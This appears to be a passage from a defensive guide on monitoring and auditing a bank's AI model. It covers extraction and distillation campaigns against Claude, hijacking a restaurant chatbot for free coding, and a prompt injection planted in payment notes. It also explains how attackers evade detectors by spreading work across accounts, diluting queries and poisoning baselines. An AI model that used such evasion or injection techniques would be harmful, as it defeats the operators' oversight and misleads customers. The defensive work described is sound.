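The clearest pattern is an account trying many wordings to find one that works. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI company that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for extracting the model's private reasoning. Nearly all failed, and the company then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. A filter that checks each request separately doesn't detect such a search, but an operator can, by counting how many of an account's messages resemble ones the filter has already blocked.

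Failed tool calls can give an even earlier warning because, as David C points out, attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works. At the invented bank, an assistant serving an honest customer has little reason to request another customer's case, so it would be unusual for the permission check to refuse three requests in one session. If refusals rise across all accounts at once, a bug in the latest update is the more likely cause.

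Timing can reveal automated clients. A person has to read a reply and type the next message, while a script may respond in a fraction of a second and keep sending messages at the same interval all night. Off-topic use is easy to spot when an assistant has a narrow purpose. The furniture shop's assistant almost never needs to write code, so the shop can count the replies that contain any. Mooney, in *Abusing AI interfaces*, also lists long instructions and nested logic as signs of injection, but notes that one toxic message may mean little, while a pattern of them would deserve attention.

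Even a whole conversation can look innocent. Anthropic found an app studio using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role play and showed no sign of the payments or the deception.

Detecting planted payment notes requires a different grouping, because the victims' own usage is normal. If a stranger sends a penny to each of 4,000 bank customers with the same note, each customer receives one odd payment and asks an ordinary question. The bank will detect the attack only if it groups payments by sender and wording, or notices the same unfamiliar telephone number in replies to dozens of customers. Counting outcomes also helps with direct attacks. A daily count of reset links sent to newly supplied addresses might have exposed the Instagram attacks much sooner than the six weeks Meta took.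 Counting will not reveal a note sent to only one customer.

### What to log and what to compute

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call. The bank's log could look like this:

| Level | What to record | What to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Time, text, tokens in and out, filter scores, source of each retrieved text | Length, topic, similarity to messages that filters have blocked |
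| Tool call | Tool, arguments, permission decision, error | Share of calls that fail |
| Session | Start, end, edits, requests for a new answer | Turns, tokens per turn, share of off-topic messages, gap between a reply and the next message |
| Account | Logins, devices, restrictions, earlier alarms | Daily tokens and sessions, compared with other accounts and with the account's own past |
| Group | Shared devices, phone numbers, payees and payers | Combined usage, near-identical messages, matching timing |
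| Whole service | Versions of the model, instructions, filters and thresholds | Total tokens, alarms per 1,000 conversations |

Without the version numbers, staff can't tell whether a change in the figures came from customers or from an update. As with the conversation history, the server should record the times and identifiers itself. The bank should count each text only once when it compares customers' usage, because the resent history would otherwise make usage in long chats look far heavier than it is.

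An hourly comparison of the tokens the provider bills with the tokens the application logs would also reveal use of a stolen API key, the credential an application uses to call a model. Thieves who use the key directly bypass the chatbot and its quotas, so the application's own log looks normal. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which thieves found an exposed key and connected it within minutes to a service that resells AI access. The charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped them. Unit 42 recommends spending limits that raise an alert when usage departs sharply from a baseline. The accounts that can change those limits need close protection, because a thief who controls one can remove the limit and switch off the alert.

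### Support chatbots as free coding tools

People can also take computing power from a shop by using its assistant as a free general-purpose model. Examples of this spread on social media in March 2026. *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), a CIO.com article, reports that shoppers had got Amazon's assistant to write a short program or give a recipe for spaghetti bolognese, and that the magazine reproduced the misuse.

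The best-known example is unconfirmed. A screenshot posted on LinkedIn appeared to show Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's assistant, answering coding questions. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treated the screenshot as real and said that Chipotle had since fixed the problem. But Chipotle told CIO.com that the post "was Photoshopped" and that Pepper does not use generative AI and cannot write code. The apparent original poster did not answer CIO.com's messages.

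Later events cast doubt on Chipotle's statement about what Pepper can do. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, the developer Maksim Soltan worked out how the chat page communicates with Pepper's server and made Pepper available to other programs as a language model. Rob Dezendorf then built it into an open-source coding tool and published it as ChipotlAI Max. According to the project page, quoted in Downes's *ChipotlAI-Max* (2026), Pepper ran on a system called Amelia and was still live. Gizmodo reports that Chipotle quickly changed its product to block such use. The original screenshot may still be fake, but the published code and Chipotle's quick fix are better evidence, and they suggest that Pepper could write programs.

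How much this costs is disputed. Nik Kale, a security specialist quoted by CIO.com, puts an ordinary support question at 200 to 300 tokens and a coding request at more than 2,000. If 5% of conversations were coding requests of 2,000 tokens and the rest took 250, the coding requests would use about 30% of all tokens, and the average conversation would cost 35% more than an ordinary one. If the coding requests increased gradually, the rise would look like slow growth in ordinary use.

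Others quoted in the article are less worried. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner says most large companies pay a flat price or run their own models, and Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asks why anyone would bother when ChatGPT has a free version. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026) suggests that companies might do best to ignore the freeloaders and focus on serving customers.

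That advice is reasonable for a shopper who asks for one recipe but poor for ChipotlAI Max, because a program that can send an assistant coding questions can also send it thousands of attacks. The operator also can't count on the law to deter people who use such programs. Lawyers interviewed by Gizmodo thought a hacking case over a free public chatbot was unlikely, though one saw more risk in publishing instructions for others. Capping reply length makes an assistant much less useful for coding, but users can split a task into small requests, so the operator also has to count tokens per session and per account.

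### One heavy account or five lighter ones

Suppose the median account that uses the bank's assistant on a given day uses 1,200 tokens, or six turns of 200. A few customers use far more, so the bank works with logarithms, which treat each doubling as an equal step. It measures the usual spread with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between each account's log₁₀ use and the median log₁₀ use. Here that is 0.2. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data and gives a robust standard deviation of about 0.297. A few accounts with enormous use barely affect this figure, but they would inflate an ordinary standard deviation and make their own use look less unusual.

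An account's score is then

*z* = (log₁₀ *x* − log₁₀ *m*) / *s*,

where *x* is its tokens that day, *m* the median and *s* the robust standard deviation. An account that uses 60,000 tokens is at 50 times the median and scores 5.7. With a threshold of 4, the bank flags any account above about 18,400 tokens, so it flags this one. If the same person spreads the work over five accounts at 12,000 tokens each, every account scores 3.4 and passes.

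Linking the accounts restores the signal. Adding up their tokens gives 60,000 again, but this method is unfair to large groups. Twenty colleagues who share an office address and use 1,200 tokens each would total 24,000 and score 4.4, although each is perfectly ordinary. It is better to combine the scores:

*Z* = (*z*₁ + … + *z*ₖ) / √*k*.

Dividing by √*k* keeps the scale the same for groups of any size, provided the accounts are independent. The twenty colleagues now score 0.

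| Accounts sharing the work | Tokens each | Score of each account | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 12,000 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 1,500 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

If an attacker spreads the work across 40 accounts, the bank can no longer detect it from volume, even if it knows the accounts belong together. However, the attacker would have to pass 40 identity checks to open them.

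The bank has to group accounts before it looks at their usage, for example by whether they share a device or pay the same new payee. If it tried every possible group of five and kept the one with the highest score, it would always find an alarming one. Honest accounts are also not always independent, since members of a family whose cards were all stolen on holiday will chat a great deal on the same day.

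The threshold of 4 is only a starting point. If the logarithm of token use followed a bell curve, about 3 of the bank's 100,000 daily accounts would exceed it by chance. Real usage probably has a longer tail, because some customers have a dozen payments to dispute. If 0.1% of accounts exceeded 18,400 tokens, staff would get 100 alarms a day, and nearly all would be false because attackers are rare. A bank with time for 30 reviews a day could set the threshold at the level that 30 accounts exceed on a typical day.

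### What model providers have found

Model providers face account-splitting on a much larger scale, from competitors who want to copy their models by distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which is legitimate with permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek, one of the three, to a US House committee.

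Anthropic's September report adds campaigns of very different shapes:

| Campaign, as attributed by Anthropic | Accounts | Volume | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million a day | About 850 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, passing on its own customers' requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | About 6 |

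A volume threshold would catch the Alibaba accounts at once. But the Moonshot accounts each sent about as many requests a day as one ordinary customer of the invented bank, so linking accounts like these requires other evidence. In one of the February cases, Anthropic noticed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and traced some accounts to individual researchers through the technical data attached to their requests. Alibaba's software added the same fixed prompt to each request.

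In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack. Anthropic also stopped new accounts from editing the earlier conversation, a common way of extracting Claude's reasoning, and added a two-stage filter with a false positive rate below 0.1%. The lesson for operators is that detection works better when each account can extract less before someone notices it.

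### Detectors that follow a sequence of queries

Early detectors of model copying looked at one account's queries over time. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model* (2026) describes two. PRADA looks for irregularities in the distribution of queries, and SEAT uses a trained similarity model to find suspicious accounts. Both rely on one account containing the whole attack, so an attacker can defeat them by spreading it over many accounts.

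Newer detectors examine traffic from many users together. In *The Hydra Account Problem*, Didit, a company that sells identity checks, cites a detector that caught every case of pure attack traffic in 14 pairings of hostile and normal queries, with a 0.3% false positive rate. Results on real chat traffic are weaker. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) hid among real users 50 accounts that asked maths training questions, each no busier than a normal account. A test of the combined traffic caught the campaign in 60% of weeks but also raised false alarms in nearly 12% of harmless weeks. Monitors of single accounts caught it in at most 1% of weeks.

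Khilar's own detectors summarise the topics of each account's queries and compare them with the previous month's traffic. They then look for a group of accounts whose topics have shifted together and check whether it stands out more than the most coordinated groups of past weeks. On 17 weeks of data not used to design them, three versions caught the campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

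Attackers can evade this detection in several ways. When half of each account's queries were ordinary ones, two of the three versions caught nothing, while the best caught the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the test. An attacker who passes on real users' requests may be impossible to detect from the queries alone, though Khilar did not simulate this. The detectors also worked only when hostile accounts made up a large share of the traffic. At 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both well calibrated and effective. At the invented bank, 50 hostile accounts would make up 0.05%.

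Such detectors also flag innocent groups. One detector flagged a company testing a model with a standard set of maths questions, from as few as three accounts, about as often as it flagged real copying. Honest groups can be very coordinated, and a group of users stands out only if it is more coordinated than the most coordinated honest group that week.

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) identifies a campaign's accounts using only the times when each request arrived and its answer ended. This is much easier when some accounts are already under suspicion. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, one version of the detector found 96% to 100% of all of them, although Khilar gave it ideal thresholds and the campaign's true size.

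The method works because one program usually controls all the accounts. If eight copies of a script take turns using 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before sending another request, at most eight accounts are busy at any moment, and another starts up as one goes quiet. Forty independent people would not take turns like this. Starting from 20% of the accounts, the method used timing to rank a random campaign account above a random outside account 92% to 100% of the time within 20 minutes, for several kinds of program. Random delays of up to 30 seconds did not hide a program that rotates through its accounts. Giving each copy of the script its own account did hide the program, but where quotas were tight, the campaign then completed only 55% to 61% as much work.

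A legitimate company that spreads one queue of jobs over several accounts produces the same timing. Khilar concludes that timing shows that accounts "share machinery, not why". The practical method for the bank is to start with an account that a permission check or a precise filter has caught, then look for others with the same device, payee, wording or timing, and have a person review the matches.

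### How baselines fail

A baseline learned from data that includes an attack treats the attack as normal. The median resists this well. If attackers held 10% of the accounts and all of them used more than the median, the bank's median would rise only from 1,200 to about 1,320 tokens. A threshold set by review capacity is much easier to manipulate because it depends on the 30 heaviest accounts. An attacker with 30 heavy accounts in the baseline could set it alone. In Khilar's study of queries, a campaign that grew slowly during the weeks used for calibration cut the best detector's catch rate from 98% to 32% and the other two detectors' rates to almost zero.

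Freezing the baseline prevents this, but a frozen baseline becomes outdated. Khilar set thresholds once, using data from early weeks, and they later raised alarms in 12% of harmless weeks instead of the intended 1%. The bank should keep a frozen baseline alongside the current one, have staff investigate any large gap between them, and remove accounts from the data once staff confirm abuse.

Slow attacks stay below a daily threshold. The five accounts at 12,000 tokens could continue like that for months. Longer totals help, because few honest customers need the assistant every day. If most customers use it about once a month, the monthly median is also about 1,200 tokens. With the same spread, an account that used 12,000 tokens every day for 30 days would score 8.4. An attacker can slow down further, but only by accepting less. In general, a detector with a false-alarm rate *α* needs on average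 about

ln(1/*α*) / *D*

weeks to catch a persistent campaign, where *D* measures how much the campaign's weekly scores differ from normal ones. With *α* at 1% and *D* at 0.5, that is about nine weeks. Halving the difference doubles the wait, so imitating ordinary customers delays detection without preventing it, as long as some difference remains.

Legitimate customers' usage also changes. If the bank's payment system fails one morning and the median doubles to 2,400 tokens, an account at 20,000 tokens scores 4.1 against the old baseline and 3.1 against that day's. Using the day's median avoids many false alarms. However, an attack from very many accounts would also raise the median, so the bank needs a separate alarm on total use that staff can check against known events. A new feature causes a similar jump, and there is no past usage to compare it with. The bank can release it to 5% of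 customers first and measure their usage before setting a threshold for everyone.

Unrelated customers can share a network, so the bank can treat a shared internet address as a reason to look for stronger links between them, but it shouldn't restrict anyone for that alone. It should also expect some honest customers to look automated, such as people who use dictation or other accessibility software.

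### Monitoring without reading every chat

Bank chats can reveal illness, debt and divorce, so staff shouldn't browse them to look for attackers. Most of the measures above don't require staff to read chats. Software can count tokens and failed calls, time the gaps between messages, and compare wording without showing the text to anyone. Staff can see scores labelled with a code instead of the customer's name, and open a transcript only after an alarm, with a recorded reason. They should start with the messages that caused the alarm.

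The data can do harm even without the text. Khilar notes in a study of timing that an eavesdropper can infer the content of encrypted chats from token lengths and timing, so detailed timing records need a deletion date as well. The bank could keep exact times for a few weeks and only daily totals after that.

This restraint makes some attacks harder to find. If a customer politely tries one new trick a week, the counts will look normal, and only someone who read the chats would notice. Reading a small random sample of chats, with names and numbers removed, is a reasonable compromise if the bank tells its customers about it.

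### Matching the response to the evidence

The more a response hurts an innocent customer, the more evidence it needs. The bank can set out in advance what justifies each one:

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the replies down | One unusual measure, such as a usage score above the threshold | Software |
| End the session | Several blocked messages with the same aim, or clear signs of an automated client | Software |
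| Ask for stronger identification | Signs of a stolen login, such as a new device together with unusual requests | Software |
| Remove tools | Refused tool calls, or hostile text in the context | Software |
| Pass to a person | Conflicting signs, or a customer who may be a victim | Software, within staff capacity |
| Suspend the account's use of the assistant | Renewed attempts after a restriction, or strong links to a confirmed attack | Staff |
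| Shut off a tool or the whole assistant | Confirmed harm that could happen to other customers too | A named manager on duty |

The bank doesn't have to go through these responses in order. If an account with access to payments triggers an alarm, the bank should remove the payment tool first. Stronger identification helps against a thief with a stolen password, but an attacker using their own account will pass the check. If the alarm was caused by a note someone else planted, suspending the account would punish the victim, so the bank should act against the note's sender.

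Slowing accounts down can also produce evidence that they are under shared control. In the study of queries, Khilar proposes slowing a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work. It also raised an alarm on 82% to 98% of honest teams whose software switches accounts automatically, so an alarm supports a suspicion of shared control but does not show bad intent.

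According to 许, Anthropic sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning, and since 24 September it has again charged for requests that its most accurate filters block. A bank can hardly charge its customers for blocked messages, but it could count each one several times against the daily quota.

Banning accounts as they turn up can warn the attacker. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a network before it acts. The bank can do the same with freeloaders by watching them for a few days to map the group. It shouldn't wait if money or customers' data are at risk.

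The bank needs to prepare for shutting off its assistant. If it turned the assistant off and one customer in ten phoned instead, staff would get 10,000 extra calls a day. It is better to have a separate switch for each tool and a version of the assistant that shows only fixed menus. The decision to shut off the assistant should depend on confirmed harm, because if alarms alone could trigger it automatically, anyone could take the service down by sending enough hostile messages.

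### When the bank blocks the wrong customer

Some restricted customers will be innocent, and few of them will complain. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successful appeals for the second half of 2024. A year later, Anthropic reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successes. About 4% of appeals succeeded in the first period and 3% in the second, which could mean that the bans were accurate or that the reviews were strict. There were only about three appeals for every hundred bans in the first period, so the share of bans that were mistaken could be higher than the 0.14% that were reversed.

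The bank should tell a restricted customer what has stopped working, how long the restriction will last and how to challenge it, without revealing the exact measure. Customers must always be able to access their money, so the app, the branch and the telephone line have to keep working. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review any appeal and see the evidence behind that decision. An expiry date on automatic restrictions protects the many customers who will never appeal. The bank can also review a random sample of unchallenged restrictions, which gives a better estimate of its error rate than appeals do.

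### Handling a confirmed attack

Suppose a customer reports that the assistant gave out a fraudster's telephone number, and staff trace it to the note that a stranger sent to 4,000 people. Deleting the note everywhere would destroy the evidence, so staff should first copy the affected conversations, memories, tool calls and version numbers to a store that nobody can edit, and pause the normal deletion of those records. They should copy the records quickly, and meanwhile the bank can contain the attack by blocking the number in all replies and keeping the sender's notes out of every context.

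The log then shows how far the attack got. In this invented case, 300 of the 4,000 customers asked about recent payments, and the model read the note in each of those conversations. It repeated the number in 120 of them, and 40 customers now have the number in a saved summary. Each of these groups needs a different response.

The 120 customers who saw the number may call it at any moment, so the bank should contact them first, through the app and by telephone. It should tell them which number is false, what the fraudster may ask for and what to do if they have already called. Staff also check those accounts for new payees and recent password changes. Next, the bank deletes the 40 poisoned summaries and everything derived from them, and empties any cache that might hold the answer. It then starts new conversations for a few of these customers on a test copy to confirm that the number no longer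 appears. The bank should also send a shorter notice to the rest of the 4,000, who can still see the note in their payment history and might call the number.

Before restoring normal service, staff replay the original attack and several variations against the repaired system, and add them to the bank's permanent tests. They also work out which measure could have alerted the bank before the customer did. In this case, it would have been the number of identical notes from one sender, which was already in the payment records on the day the pennies were sent.

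## Checking the controls against standards and regulators' expectations

A bank must also convince people who didn't build these controls, such as its internal auditors and its supervisor, that they work. Governments, standards bodies and banking associations have published many criteria for judging such controls. Most cover testing with hostile inputs and monitoring in general terms, but few cover how long a conversation may last or what an assistant may remember. An auditor who checks only the listed items could approve an assistant that can still act against its customer because of instructions in a payment note.

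### General standards and the EU AI Act

The European standards body ETSI published a baseline for securing AI models and systems as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and as a European Standard, EN 304 223, in early 2026. Both are voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to them. The 13 principles cover the stages from design to disposal, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The 2025 text requires operators to log system and user actions but only recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies, so an operator could meet the logging requirement without reading the logs.

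OWASP's list of risks for language model applications has no legal force, but it is a convenient checklist. The 2025 edition includes prompt injection, excessive agency (giving a model more tools or permissions than its job needs), and unbounded consumption, for which OWASP recommends rate limits and quotas.

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Federal agencies must follow it, and other organisations can adopt it. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI system, including generative assistants. In December 2025 it issued a preliminary draft of a broader cybersecurity profile for AI. These drafts help with planning, but an auditor can't fail an organisation for not meeting them.

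Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding, but only for high-risk systems, which must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It names data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err but not prompt injection, though the wording is broad enough to cover it. An assistant that assesses customers' creditworthiness would be high-risk, but one that answers questions about accounts normally would not. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An auditor should therefore check the date in the current consolidated text, since older summaries give only the original one.

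### Rules that mention sessions or memory

The rules that explicitly set session limits mostly concern logins and were not written for language models. Control AC-12 of SP 800-53 has a system end a user's session automatically after conditions that the organisation defines. AC-10 limits how many sessions an account may have open at once, but neither control specifies a number.

Under the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 on payments, a customer who has logged in to a payment account online may be inactive for at most five minutes. The ten-minute idle timeout in the earlier example would therefore be too long for a bank in the EU whose chat shows account data.

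Neither text limits what goes into the model's context. A bank could log a customer out after five minutes and still load the same poisoned history when the customer returns. OWASP comes closer in its separate list for AI agents, published in December 2025, with an entry on memory and context poisoning. OWASP recommends keeping users' sessions apart, tracking where memories came from and letting unverified ones expire, but doesn't specify how soon they should expire.

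Rules on data retention usually specify how long an organisation must keep records. The AI Act, for example, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep those systems' logs for at least six months.

### Singapore's guidelines and its banks' handbook

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. It issued the final version on 7 October 2026, and the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. They take effect on 7 October 2027 for oversight and risk management systems, and on 7 October 2028 for controls over the life cycle of an AI system and for the institution's capabilities, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial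 Intelligence Risk Management*. An assistant's filters, tests and monitoring would mostly fall under the 2028 date.

MAS guidelines are not law, and breaching them is not an offence, but MAS can consider poor compliance when it judges how risky an institution is. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) summarises the expectations as clear accountability, management of risks across the life cycle, management of third-party risks, and effort in proportion to the risk. These expectations are so general that a bank could meet them with either strong or weak injection defences. More specific guidance may follow for assistants that can take actions. *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026) reported that MAS was working with the industry on such safeguards in July. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what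 further guidance would help.

Voluntary companion documents contain the practical detail. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes two from March 2026. MAS released a toolkit for putting the proposed guidelines into practice, and four days later Singapore's banking association published a handbook. The handbook's cover is dated May 2025, about ten months before its release.

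The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) groups its controls under nine headings, including filtering, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and human review. Several controls resemble those a bank needs against prompt injection, but a bank could implement them exactly as written and still be exposed to it.

| Control in the handbook | How a bank could comply and remain exposed |
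|---|---|
| A tool screens users' prompts before the model processes them | Payment notes and documents reach the model by another route |
| A tool screens replies before the user sees them; the main model may do this itself | A model that an attacker has steered may approve its own reply |
| Testers use adversarial prompts, including prompt injection, and measure harms such as privacy breaches, bias and hateful content | None of the five example harms is an action the customer didn't authorise |
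| Staff monitor accuracy, bias and toxicity | A polite phishing message can score well on all of them |

None of the handbook's 24 technical controls limits the length of a session or what an assistant remembers. This is partly because the working group came from the banks' data management side and left cybersecurity, data leaks and third-party risks to other committees. The group also calls its framework neither exhaustive nor prescriptive. The handbook's two worked examples are summarising documents and writing code, so a bank has to work out for itself how the controls apply to a customer chat. The handbook is useful on governance, but an auditor shouldn't treat it as a security standard.

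It is right, however, that the bank should not go ahead with a use that isn't economically viable with proper safeguards, a principle many operators would rather avoid. This agrees with the NCSC's advice on intolerable risk.

### The US framework and Hong Kong's circulars

The US Treasury released the more detailed Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework in February 2026. According to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, a public-private partnership developed it from a general NIST framework, which is also voluntary, and the Treasury plans four more resources on subjects including fraud and digital identity.

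KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) explains that a bank using the framework answers a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption. The stage determines how many of the 230 control objectives apply, from 21 at the first stage to all of them at the last. A bank at the second stage has no AI that interacts with outsiders or handles sensitive data. The invented bank, whose assistant shows customers their balances, would therefore be at the third stage or higher.

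For each objective, a reference guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence, a total of 1,150 controls and 920 pieces of evidence. If an auditor spent 15 minutes on each piece, reviewing the evidence alone would take 230 hours. Even that many items don't guarantee a thorough audit. The objective that KPMG prints in full is to identify the laws that apply to AI and build them into policies and procedures, which a bank could largely demonstrate with documents. KPMG, which contributed to the framework and sells help in applying it, acknowledges that the samples are illustrative and that the framework is neither a risk assessment nor a complete catalogue of controls.

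Hong Kong's regulators have relied on shorter circulars, which are not statutes but which supervisors expect firms to follow. In August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) told banks to keep a person in the loop during the early stages of customer-facing generative AI, and to let customers opt out where possible. A November 2024 circular from the Securities and Futures Commission covers firms that use language models in securities business and treats investment advice as a high-risk use. The city also runs a sandbox where firms can try out generative AI with supervisors' guidance, though taking part does not certify a firm's assistant. Linklaters' *Asia Financial Regulatory Bulletin April 2026* (2026) reports that the four financial regulators opened the sandbox to a broader range of firms and that the HKMA set out how banks should plan for emerging technologies.

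### Dividing duties between operator and provider

An operator that rents a model is still responsible for what the model does to customers. Singapore's final guidelines hold financial institutions accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, even if third parties develop or operate it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The operator still depends on the provider for things it can't do itself, so the contract has to commit the provider to doing them.

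| Matter | Model provider | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to injection | Trains the model and reports test results with the number of attempts | Tests the complete assistant |
| Changes of model | Gives notice and names any fallback model | Repeats its tests before customers use the new version |
| Tools and permissions | Supplies a format for tool calls | Chooses the tools and checks every call |
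| Conversations and memory | Discloses what it stores and for how long | Keeps the true record and decides what returns to the context |
| Misuse | Watches for stolen keys and for attacks across many operators | Watches its own accounts and contacts affected customers |

The Association of Banks in Singapore's handbook, by contrast, leaves "System Context & Design" mainly to the developers of the underlying models and gives banks limited influence over it. This is a poor fit for a customer-facing assistant, because the bank decides whether its assistant can send money or change an email address, and that decision affects the damage from an attack more than any other.

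The EU AI Act uses "provider" for whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A bank that builds a credit-assessment assistant on a rented model would therefore be the provider of that high-risk system and would have the duties under Article 15, even though another company trained the model.

A small operator may lack the bargaining power to get detailed test results or notice of model changes. It should then assume that the model could become easier to attack without warning, and limit the assistant's tools accordingly.

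Someone at the operator then has to accept the remaining risk, and it should be the executive who runs the service and can withdraw the assistant. If the security team signs off instead, the person who wants an extra tool doesn't have to answer for the danger it adds. The board should set limits, for example that no customer may lose money without giving approval outside the chat.

The executive should sign a specific statement of the risk, since "residual risk: low" is too vague to hold anyone to. The invented bank would record that attackers will probably steer its assistant about twice a day, and that the worst result is a misleading reply, because those conversations can't move money. It would also estimate the cost of compensating customers who act on a misleading reply. The acceptance should lapse after a year, or earlier if the bank adds a tool or changes the model.

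### The dispute over detailed rules

Regulators could avoid much of this uncertainty by writing exact requirements. An auditor can check whether a bank ends idle sessions after five minutes, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether the bank manages risks "across the life cycle". Exact rules also help security staff get money for controls that their managers would otherwise postpone.

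Financial firms mostly prefer principles to prescriptive rules. According to Tan, MAS reported "strong support" among respondents for a principles-based approach in proportion to risk. One respondent was ASIFMA, a trade association with about 150 members, including banks, asset managers and law firms. It argued in a January 2026 letter that the draft still relied on assumptions from traditional machine learning and that prescriptive rules "may quickly become obsolete" (ASIFMA, 2026).

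The recent history of injection defences supports that argument. A rule written in 2024 might well have required delimiters around untrusted text, a defence that adaptive attackers overcame a year later. Microsoft raised its first turn cap for Bing after four days. MAS took almost eleven months to finalise its draft guidelines, and the part on life cycle controls takes effect nearly three years after the draft appeared. If that part had prescribed a particular filter, banks might now be preparing to install one that attackers could already beat.

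ASIFMA's other main objection was to the compliance burden. It feared that the draft would impose full AI governance on low-impact internal tools, and that having to register every attribute of every AI use would discourage firms from adopting new ones. It also asked whether several agents running on one system would each need an entry. These objections are reasonable for an internal tool that flags odd figures in a spreadsheet but much weaker for an assistant that reads customers' accounts, and ASIFMA itself accepts stricter oversight for high-impact AI.

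The letter also shows why principles alone don't satisfy the firms that ask for them. Firms want to know what will pass an inspection, but they also want to choose how to comply. ASIFMA asked MAS to clarify what "materially dependent" on AI means, but warned it against thresholds that would restrict firms' own judgement. It also asked for examples of what belongs in the register. It raised the idea of an official template, but reported that its members were divided because some feared the template would become a rule.

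In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, Linklaters judged the principles-based draft less prescriptive than the EU AI Act but still expected its detailed controls to require major compliance exercises.

The best compromise is for rules to be exact about results and flexible about methods. If the rule is that text from a stranger must never be able to start a payment, an auditor can test it, and the bank is free to use permissions, confirmation or a better technique not yet invented. If the rule only requires an input filter, the bank could meet it with a useless one. Exact numbers suit the few matters that change slowly, such as login timeouts and log retention.

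### An audit that tests the controls

The table below applies that approach to the controls in the earlier sections. An auditor should run the tests on a copy of the assistant with invented customer records, except where a test needs the live records.

| Control | Evidence to request | Test | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of who can write into the context | The list, with an owner for each source | Pick ten retrieved texts from the live log and find their sources on the list | The list contains only the chat box |
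| Permissions outside the model | The policy code and the service account's access rights | Send a tool call for another customer's data directly, without the model | The rule appears only in the model's instructions |
| Confirmation of payments | The code that writes the request | Make the model describe a false amount and check what the customer sees | The model writes the request, or a "yes" in the chat is enough |
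| Input filters | Thresholds, and false positive rates by language | Put a text that the filter blocks in the chat into a payment note | The only figures come from the vendor |
| Checks on replies | The list of secrets, links and data that the check covers | Replace the model with a script that returns a forbidden reply | The evidence is that the model refused to answer |
| Record of the conversation | A description of where the history is stored | Alter an earlier message in the browser's request | The server accepts the altered message |
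| Session limits | The usage data behind each limit | Trigger a restriction, then start a new session | The restriction disappears |
| Persistent memory | Every stored field, with its source and expiry date | Put a harmless marked sentence in a payment note and look for it in the context of the next session | Nobody can find the entries derived from a given text |
| Usage monitoring | Recent alarms and what staff did about them | Run test accounts above the threshold and time the response | Alarms have no recorded outcome |
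| Adversarial testing | Reports with the number of attempts and the version tested | Replay past successful attacks on the current version | The report gives a success rate without the number of attempts |
| Emergency switches | The name of the manager on duty | Switch off one tool at night | Switching it off requires a software update |
| Accepted risk | The signed statement | Ask the signatory to describe the worst result | The assistant has gained tools since the signature |

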